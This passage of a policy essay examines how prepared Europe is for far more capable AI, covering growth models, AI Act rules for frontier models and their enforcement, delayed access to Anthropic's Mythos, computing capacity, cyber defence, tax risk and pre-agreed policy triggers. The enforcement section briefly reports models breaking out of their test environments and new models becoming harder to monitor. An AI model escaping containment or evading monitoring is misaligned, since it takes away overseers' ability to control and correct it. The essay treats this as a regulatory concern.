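The task-based estimates are so small that slow growth can't confirm them. An energy shock could hide a gain of 0.2 points a year, and a good year for exports could raise growth by as much without any help from AI. But if European productivity growth rose by a full point for several years, with the largest increases in the industries that use AI most, the IMF estimate would be far too low. Firms' records could reveal a problem earlier. If they showed that firms profitably used AI in half of the tasks it can affect, the assumption of 18 per cent would be too low, whatever the growth rate was.

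Erdil and Besiroglu predict explosive growth only once AI can replace most workers, so slow growth today is little evidence against it. Their model would be hard to defend if AI and affordable robots could do nearly every job for ten years, firms could buy as many as they wanted, and the economy still grew by only 3 per cent a year. An earlier test is whether progress in chip or drug design speeds up once AI does almost all the work. If it didn't, the feedback from ideas to more ideas would be weaker than the model requires. Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress is mild evidence that the feedback is too weak, but people still lead most of its research.

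Jones and Tonetti's argument would be wrong if growth passed 10 per cent a year while people still did a large share of essential tasks. Economists could also test it without waiting for AGI by tracking spending. If office work and physical work are poor substitutes, then as AI makes office work cheaper, people should spend a smaller share on it and a larger share on care, building and repairs. If the share spent on automated work held steady or rose as its price fell, the two would be better substitutes than Jones and Tonetti assume, and the gains from automating office work would be larger. European statistics offices already publish each industry's prices and output, but they would need finer categories to separate automated work from the rest.

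## What Europe has in place for much more capable AI

Economists don't yet know which growth model is right, so it matters what Europe could do if AI became far more capable than its strategies assume. Europe's best preparation for this so far is legal.

### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train it. Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about a month, and a gigafactory with 100,000 of them would reach it in about three days.

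Computing power is a practical but imperfect threshold because developers can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so a model in mid-2026 would need only an eighth as much to match one that just crossed the threshold in mid-2024, and would fall well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

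Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, describes the risks lawmakers had in mind, including help with building weapons, models that escape human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital creates no duties, but Article 55 requires developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

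The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the duties. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and the Code lists self-improvement among the possible causes. The EU had this text more than a year before von der Leyen warned Parliament about self-improving models.

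The Code leaves each developer to decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and then to judge whether its own model stays within that limit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawmakers had postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU is therefore policing frontier models before most hiring software, which is surprising because it mostly describes AI as a tool for business.

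The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name its recipients. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. If that many companies missed a fairly simple duty, some may also be failing to meet the harder ones.

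After safety failures, the Commission's questions became more serious. In September it was questioning several companies about models that had broken out of their test environments, and a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

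If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Three months is a short time for a regulator's first cases, but Anthropic took about as long to move from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

The Commission also has trouble checking what companies tell it. Uuk reports that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the complaint follows from how the Code works.

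Even perfect enforcement would leave large gaps. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it does little to constrain a developer that keeps its best model for its own research, where self-improvement would probably begin. A recall would take a model away from European users, but a hacker elsewhere could still use it. A model that passed every test in the Code could still put a million accountants out of work. The Act also does not cover military AI.

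The Act covers products in the single market because the EU's powers are strongest there, and the lawmakers who wrote it took extreme risks seriously enough to name them. It would therefore be wrong to blame these gaps on the view of AI as a normal technology.

### Who would notice a sudden leap

Negele and colleagues judged in late 2025 that the AI Office was comparatively well staffed but had a narrow mandate and a fairly small budget. It had more than 125 employees that year, but many worked on industrial policy, research or other parts of the Act. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced AI almost exclusively, had about £66 million a year.

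The AI Office has since gained a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This may be its easiest way to get early warning, because a laboratory's employees would know about a leap in capability months before anyone outside tested the model.

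The AI Office is following the right issues. In April it gathered experts to discuss how Europe could build, choose and control frontier models, and whether governments can keep up with the technology's speed (European Commission). In November it briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, Uuk reports. So at least one part of the Commission is tracking the automation of AI research, the development that would most disrupt the other parts' economic plans.

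Its ability to test models is further behind. The Commission is preparing secure environments for examining them, according to etailment. A separate EU facility should open in 2027 to evaluate advanced models, with a focus on cybersecurity (The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*). Until then the Commission will depend heavily on developers, outside contractors and friendly governments.

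France's INESIA is a partnership between existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer-science institute Inria. It is not a separate legal entity, so it can draw on good researchers but has to share them with their employers. Germany had no equivalent when Negele and colleagues wrote, and they noted that Germany was missing from key international forums on AI safety. The country left most of this work to the BSI, its cybersecurity agency, until Merz announced an AI security institute in November 2026. Such an institute needs time to recruit people and win developers' trust.

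France and Germany have done less than Britain, probably because they saw AI as an industrial question, and that framing probably did some harm. Neither money nor the law explains the difference, because £66 million is a tiny part of either national budget and both governments control their own security policy. Germany could have hired fifty researchers in 2023 even without Britain's ties to Google DeepMind and American intelligence.

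### Five months without Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted who could use it. It chose about 40 organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, could not test the model, though its staff learned something about it by talking to the developers (dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP*, 2026).

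A month later, no EU or national authority in the Union had tested it. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, told German members of parliament that her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, which cites Politico. That worked because the allies were willing to share, but the agency responsible for protecting German networks knew about the threat only second-hand.

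On 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. Info.sk reports that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners, including those living in the United States, access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The order came in an unpublished letter, so European customers couldn't read the reasons for it.

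By 1 July the US had lifted the block (ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026)), but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they would get Mythos. By 10 September ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)), but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

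The EU therefore waited five months for a version of a model that Britain had tested from the start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows about 2.4-fold in five months. Such a delay would hardly matter for most technologies, but with AI it can leave an agency preparing for the wrong attacks.

Britain had no AI law to compel Anthropic, but it had people who could run useful tests and a working relationship with the laboratories. Business Standard reports that the British institute also went without Mythos 5.1, so expertise didn't guarantee access either. The EU's legal powers began only in August, and ENISA gained access through negotiation. Most of the delay seems to have come from politics in Washington and the lack of an established European tester, for which the framing of AI as a normal technology is only indirectly to blame.

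The shutdown in June did little economic harm. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models had only just appeared, so probably no European company had built its business on them. A similar order would do more harm if hospitals had been using the model for two years. The potential harm grows as the adoption programme succeeds, unless the hospitals can quickly switch to a different model.

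American controls might also stop working. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because people around the world could get it for free. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes two differences with frontier models: developers keep them on their own servers, and running one usually takes a data centre. Free models could still catch up, as encryption software did, but Plattner warned in May that several Chinese companies had stopped updating their free models.

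### Computing power and bargaining power

Europe still has under 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 78 per cent for the United States and 11 per cent for China, according to Snabe's November 2026 blueprint in HuffPost Greece. Mesazhi's *Evropa ka 12-18 muaj kohë për mbetur në garë* cites Epoch AI estimates of up to 75 per cent for the United States and up to 15 per cent for China. The numbers depend on what is counted, but nothing suggests that Europe increased its share during the year. Snabe expects two American sites, with a combined 2.4 gigawatts, to have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026.

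To reach his target of 15 per cent by 2030, Europe would need 36 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, fifteen times as much as those two sites. In September 2026 more than a dozen economists, politicians and AI experts published a *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* with the same target. They included Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, a former vice-president of the Commission. Another member of the group, the German economist Monika Schnitzer, said Europe would need another 45 gigawatts and about €1.3 trillion of investment to reach it, according to krone.at's *Experten-Papier*.

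Spread over four years, €1.3 trillion is €325 billion a year, far more than the entire EU budget. The experts want governments to commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors (Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026)). Investors would need a reason to come, and only 5 to 6 per cent of the world's private AI investment goes to Europe. The gap here is mostly in money, electricity and permits. European leaders might have started building sooner if they had believed in AGI in 2018, but if they changed their minds in 2026, they still couldn't get a power station built by 2027.

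The estimate that Europe's models trail the leaders by six to twelve months dates from late 2025, and signs since then are not encouraging. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said in June that the French company Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU is also America's largest trading partner, with $976 billion of trade in 2024, compared with $582 billion for China. Negele and colleagues think this bargaining power is hard to use because of geopolitical sensitivities and because partners may worry about powerful AI spreading further.

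If ASML stopped deliveries, the effect would also be slow, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own. The shortage would build up over months or years, whereas the American order in June cut off European users almost at once. Threatening to withhold machines would also invite retaliation, since ASML buys essential parts from the United States. The Dutch government rather than the EU grants most of ASML's export licences, so Brussels could not make the threat itself.

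Researchers quoted by The Decoder drew opposite conclusions from the shutdown. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match Mythos and should secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan would be far cheaper, but the threats would be credible only if European governments were ready to accept a trade war over access to software. Whether they are is a political question that a new AI strategy could not settle.

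### A sudden rise in cyberattacks

Europe has a plan for AI-assisted hacking. Thirty members of the European Parliament asked for one in early May, and the European Commission published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July. Two months is fast for the EU, which suggests that the Commission can move quickly when the danger is concrete.

The plan focuses on fixing software flaws quickly. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find a flaw, but defenders must then write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine left unfixed. The Commission therefore wants organisations to use AI to find flaws sooner, and ENISA is to help them fix open-source software that many others depend on.

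The plan set out nine main actions, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission should have a secure platform for testing AI and conditions under which European organisations can use restricted models. If those conditions had existed in April, ENISA might have spent less of the summer negotiating. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports €200 million of funding until the current budget ends in 2027, which is less than 50 cents per resident.

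That is not much money for the threat von der Leyen described in September. The evaluation facility will not open until 2027, and a law requiring manufacturers to build secure products won't fully apply until the end of that year. The *Transformative AI Strategy* also calls for governments to include AI in their crisis plans, covering biological threats as well as cyberattacks (Tech.eu).

Treating AI as a normal technology did little harm in cybersecurity. Hacking is a familiar danger, and Europe already has agencies and laws to deal with it, so officials could respond without taking a view on AGI. They struggle because funding and legislation arrive more slowly than new models.

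### Jobs and taxes

If AI suddenly replaced many office workers, national unemployment insurance would be their first source of support. It would pay out automatically, whatever the cause of the job losses, but in most countries the higher benefits last for a limited time, often a year or two.

The EU has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large redundancies, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. It can spend about €35 million a year. If 1 per cent of the EU's 200 million or so workers lost their jobs, it could spend less than €20 on each of them.

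The pandemic showed that governments can find much more money when they have to. In April 2020 the Commission proposed SURE, a scheme of cheap loans to help member states pay people whose employers had cut their hours. Ministers approved it within seven weeks, and it lent €98 billion. A government could reasonably say it would do the same again, but SURE was designed on the assumption that people would go back to their old jobs once the virus had passed. If AI could do those jobs permanently, wage subsidies would only give governments time to work out another response.

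Von der Leyen promised a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026 after acknowledging that young people were struggling to find first jobs (Help Net Security). Judging by its title, the act appears to be more about job quality than job loss.

Taxes are a bigger problem. EU countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from labour, about €3.6 trillion a year including social insurance contributions. If total pay fell by a tenth, governments would lose around €360 billion a year, about twice the EU budget, just as more people claimed benefits. Some of the lost pay would become company profits. If all of it did, and governments taxed those profits at 25 per cent, they would recover a little over half of the lost revenue. They would recover much less if the profits went to an AI developer in California, so dependence on foreign models is a fiscal risk as well as a security risk.

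Snabe's blueprint is mostly about adoption, but he sees part of this. HuffPost Greece reports that he recommends reforming tax and social insurance because technology, rather than human work, will produce a growing share of wealth. He may be thinking of a gradual change, since he was advising on industrial policy and expects the EU to have 30 million fewer people of working age by 2050. Still, the recommendation is unusual for an industrial adviser, and it would be useful even if AI spread slowly.

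The main AI strategies contain no plan for such a loss of revenue, but finance ministries may have worked through the case privately, as they do for bank failures. The EU's budget rules also let ministers relax the limits on deficits in a severe downturn, as they did from 2020 to 2023. The extra borrowing would cover a temporary loss but would not replace a tax base that had permanently shrunk.

The Commission can't fill this gap alone, because EU tax measures generally need every government's agreement, but national governments could publish their own plans. Vestager attributes the gap to governments across the Union either not taking AI seriously or being busy with other priorities (Tech.eu). Both are probably true, and few ministers would want to announce a plan for mass unemployment before an election. But treating AI as a normal technology contributes more to this gap than to any other.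 A finance ministry that expects AI to raise productivity by a few tenths of a percentage point a year will see it as a source of revenue and have little reason to ask what happens if revenue falls.

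## Which policies hold up whether or not AI proves transformative

A finance ministry can plan for a fall in income tax revenue without expecting one, because the plan costs almost nothing compared with an unexpected deficit. A large data centre costs billions, so the same reasoning may not justify building one. A government can tell the two cases apart by asking how each policy would turn out in several futures.

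*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends a formal version of this approach, Robust Decision Making. Analysts run a strategy through hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They then look for a strategy that does acceptably well in nearly all of these futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. The EU already uses a looser method, strategic foresight, in its crisis planning. Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe an exercise in which the Brussels think tank CEPS asked 21 experts and stakeholders how AI might affect European innovation and jobs by 2045, and which policies would lead to a good outcome in each scenario.

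### Three futures

Three futures are enough for a rough comparison. In the first, slow diffusion, AI keeps improving, but firms and public offices take decades to reorganise around it. AI adds between 0.1 and slightly over 1 percentage point to annual growth, and most people stay in work.

In the second scenario, AGI with bottlenecks, AI can do most office work by 2040, but people still do much of the physical and in-person work. Output rises by perhaps a fifth to a half over ten or fifteen years, and then growth slows. Millions of office workers lose their jobs or accept lower pay.

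In the third scenario, explosive growth, AI and robots can do nearly every job, including research and making more robots. World output grows by 30 per cent a year, and Europe's share depends largely on who owns the machines.

| Policy | Slow diffusion | AGI with bottlenecks | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for adoption | Pays, because growth depends on how widely firms use AI | Pays if users can change supplier; does harm if one supplier can halt essential services | Adds little, since firms would rush to adopt anyway, and may deepen dependence |
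| Skills | Pays, because firms need people who can adapt AI to their work | Pays for work that AI can't do; wastes trainees' time if AI learns the new job too | Helps briefly, until machines can do the new jobs |
| Gigafactories, built now | Pay only if ordinary customers fill them before the chips age | Pay if Europe is short of computing power and has good models to run | Could pay most, but the planned ones are small and might encourage a race |
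| Model evaluation | Pays, because it finds security flaws and helps buyers choose | Pays, because it gives early warning | Pays if it already exists; there would be no time to build it |
| Secured access to foreign models | Pays modestly, since buyers have alternatives | Pays most, because losing access would be very costly | Pays if the supplier's government keeps its word |
| Fiscal and labour contingency plans | Cost little and help in an ordinary recession | Pay most, because pay and income tax could fall while most other costs remain | Pay, but must also cover who owns the AI |

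Only the last three policies are worthwhile in all three futures, and they also cost the least. The EU's economic programme consists mostly of the first three.

Loss of access can do damage in any of these futures, because it depends on politics as well as technology. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which co-published the study by Negele and colleagues, therefore uses five scenarios in *AI Preparedness*. Three of them differ mainly in who controls AI and whether governments cooperate. Seven CFG staff scored more than forty policies and kept twenty that did well in every scenario.

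CFG rates in-house expertise and AI safety research as valuable in every scenario, which supports the table's verdict on evaluation. But none of its twenty verdicts rates a policy as harmful in any scenario, even though CFG warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. This is partly because the staff had already removed options that did badly in at least one scenario, and perhaps partly because they were scoring ideas drawn largely from their own earlier work.

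Gigafactories are the hardest policy to judge. Negele and colleagues estimate that the five planned sites would together have about 500,000 advanced chips, whereas OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. The sites could still be useful to European companies and researchers, but they would not make Europe a leading owner of AI workers. They would also need a great deal of electricity, and PISM warns that the EU might have to import more gas to generate it. The United States already provided 16.5 per cent of the EU's gas in 2024, so gigafactories could make Europe more dependent on American fuel even if they reduced its dependence on American computers.

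A forum post titled *Europe 2031*, a reply to the scenario of the same name, describes a worse outcome. In it, Europe builds data centres on a huge scale, weakens its own standards to do so, and neglects international efforts to slow AI development, while the United States keeps its lead. The post offers this as one possible story rather than a forecast, but it is a useful warning against assuming that money is all a failed investment can lose.

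Access and evaluation depend on each other, since experts can't test a model they haven't been given. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer for Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. An evaluation office also needs good security, because thieves who couldn't break into a laboratory might target the regulator instead.

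The EU could use access to its market to bargain for access to AI. Negele and colleagues point out that Switzerland had to accept the free movement of people to get partial access to the single market. The EU might similarly ask AI companies for guaranteed capabilities or computing capacity. But no company can promise to disobey its own government, so Europe would also need an agreement with the US government.

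### When a precaution pays for itself

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs €10 billion and would avert a loss of €180 billion, about 1 per cent of the EU's yearly output. The preparation is worthwhile if

chance of the loss × €180 billion > €10 billion

The chance therefore has to exceed about 5.6 per cent. A €200 billion investment that averts the same €180 billion loss is never worth making for that reason alone, because it would cost more than it saved even if the loss were certain.

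The result for the smaller sum depends on several other assumptions.

| Assumption about the €10 billion | Chance of the loss needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Useless unless the loss threatens, but then always works | 5.6 per cent |
| Half of the spending is useful anyway | 2.8 per cent |
| The loss is ten years away, and governments discount future money by 3 per cent a year | 7.5 per cent |
| Preparation works only half the time | 11.1 per cent |
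| The loss is ten years away and preparation works only half the time | 14.9 per cent |

For comparison, combining the forecasts Epoch AI collected with an even chance of a large power shift gives a probability of 9 to 20 per cent by 2040. This isn't the probability of this particular loss, but it suggests the case for preparing is good under most of these assumptions and doubtful under the last.

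The larger investment looks better if it earns money in the meantime. If ordinary customers paid €150 billion to use the data centres, the net cost would be €50 billion and the break-even chance about 28 per cent. So the case for gigafactories depends mostly on demand from businesses and researchers, and the Commission could make that case without mentioning AGI.

Europe could also wait before committing most of the money. Spending €200 billion now to avert a possible loss of €400 billion would pay only if the chance of that loss exceeded 50 per cent. Governments could instead spend €5 billion on sites, permits and grid connections first, and the €200 billion only once the danger was clear. That plan would pay if the chance of the loss exceeded 2.5 per cent. But if building late averted only €220 billion of the loss, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent, and if it averted less than €200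 billion, waiting would never pay.

CFG proposes something close to that first step. It wants governments to designate "special compute zones", with fast permits and good power supplies, and let private companies decide whether to build. Old coal plants would suit this well because many already have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. The Commission says data-centre permits can take more than 48 months, so a government that applied only after a leap in AI could wait four years for them.

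### Agreeing on the response in advance

Waiting works only if governments know which developments should prompt them to act. A trigger is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that sets off an action officials have already prepared. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on measuring which jobs AI could affect, argues that policies with clear triggers withstand forecasting errors better than policies built on a single forecast.

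Loss of access to leading models is the easiest sign to observe. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American order reached the company at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, or 11.21 p.m. in Brussels. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reported that on the following Monday Virkkunen called for cooperation and wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

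With a plan in place, hospitals, power companies and public offices could have begun responding that weekend. They would already have listed the services that relied on each model and tested a substitute. In June they could have switched to Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect. A wider order might leave only open models running on European computers, so the plan would need to reserve enough computing power for essential services.

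Automation of AI research is harder to measure. Anthropic rates its own progress, so a trigger would need an outside test, such as whether AI agents can complete unpublished research projects well enough to satisfy the original researchers. If the agents passed repeatedly, EU leaders could meet within a month, the Commission could bring forward its review of the AI Act, and evaluators could receive money already set aside for them.

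A fall in entry-level hiring might be the first sign of trouble for workers, since a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone. But hiring also falls in recessions, so statisticians would have to compare young people's jobs in occupations that AI can affect with those in occupations it can't. A gap of, say, 15 per cent lasting a year could trigger an extension of unemployment benefits and a requirement that finance ministries publish their tax options. The comparison would still be imperfect, because *AI Exposure Scores* finds that a single score doesn't capture how exposure to AI changes over time or between places.

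The EU has used triggers before, some more automatic than others. In December 2022, during the energy crisis, ministers adopted a limit on gas prices that would apply automatically if the price for next-month delivery at the main Dutch trading hub exceeded €180 per megawatt-hour for three working days and was €35 above a reference price for liquefied gas on the same days. Prices fell and the limit never took effect, but ministers had agreed in advance when to act.

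Another gas law that year left more to politicians. It set a voluntary target for countries to cut their gas use by 15 per cent, and allowed ministers to make the cut compulsory by declaring a "Union alert". This is probably a better model for AI than the price limit, because no measure of AI capability is as reliable as a market price. Officials could agree that a given sign would require ministers to meet and vote on a prepared plan, but would not put the plan into effect automatically.

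The EU budget also has precedents. A government can apply to the EU Solidarity Fund after a natural disaster that causes direct damage of more than €3 billion, in 2011 prices, or 0.6 per cent of its national income. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund normally requires at least 200 job losses at one company within four months. That trigger would miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because graduates who aren't hired don't count as job losses.

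Larger sums could come from the Commission's July 2025 proposal for the 2028–2034 budget, which includes loans of up to about €400 billion to governments in a severe crisis. Governments and Parliament would have to approve the use of these loans, but they could save time by agreeing beforehand that a sudden loss of jobs to AI counts as such a crisis.

Time matters because a single government can sometimes delay all the others. Negele and colleagues recall that a Hungarian veto delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine and forced the EU to improvise another way to fund it. An agreement on triggers might also need unanimity, but governments can reach one more easily before they know who will lose most.

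Triggers can also come too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some heads of leading laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and warns that many preparations might not be ready by then. A government shouldn't wait for a trigger to hire people who can test models, because it needs them to tell whether the trigger has been reached.

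### Hype, scarce staff and dependence

Some critics would reject even cheap preparation. The scientists who asked von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast might say that an official AGI plan lends state authority to companies' marketing. The risk is real, especially if those companies help write the plan. But a plan with triggers requires them to prove their claims before much public money is spent. The AI Continent Action Plan instead used the prospect of AGI to argue for immediate spending on gigafactories.

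Preparing for AGI could also take staff away from work on present harms, such as biased hiring software. The EU could easily afford a team of fifty researchers, which would cost €15 million a year at €300,000 each, but hiring them would be harder. According to Negele and colleagues, Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for every vacancy for an advanced AI engineer, so a new AGI team might well recruit from the offices that enforce the existing rules.

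Some of the work overlaps, which weakens this objection. *AI Exposure Scores* lists "no regret" policies that include incident reporting, technical expertise in government and stronger protection for workers, all of which also help with today's AI. But a specialist in loss of control may know little about employment law. Higher pay could attract more people from industry, as CFG recommends, though the EU would then need rules to stop them from favouring former employers.

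The last objection is that adoption itself deepens dependence on foreign models. For example, Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission's own generative AI service, GPT@EC, should cost about €7 million over three years and relies on existing cloud contracts. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million under those contracts between 2020 and 2024.

Avoiding AI would do Europe serious harm, particularly if diffusion is slow and the gains go to whoever uses it best. A better response is to attach a condition to public money. For example, a hospital that receives a grant for AI would have to show once a year that it can switch to another supplier. This would protect the hospital well as long as the alternatives are nearly as good. If the best models are far ahead of the rest, a hospital that lost access to them could keep running, but with a much weaker system.
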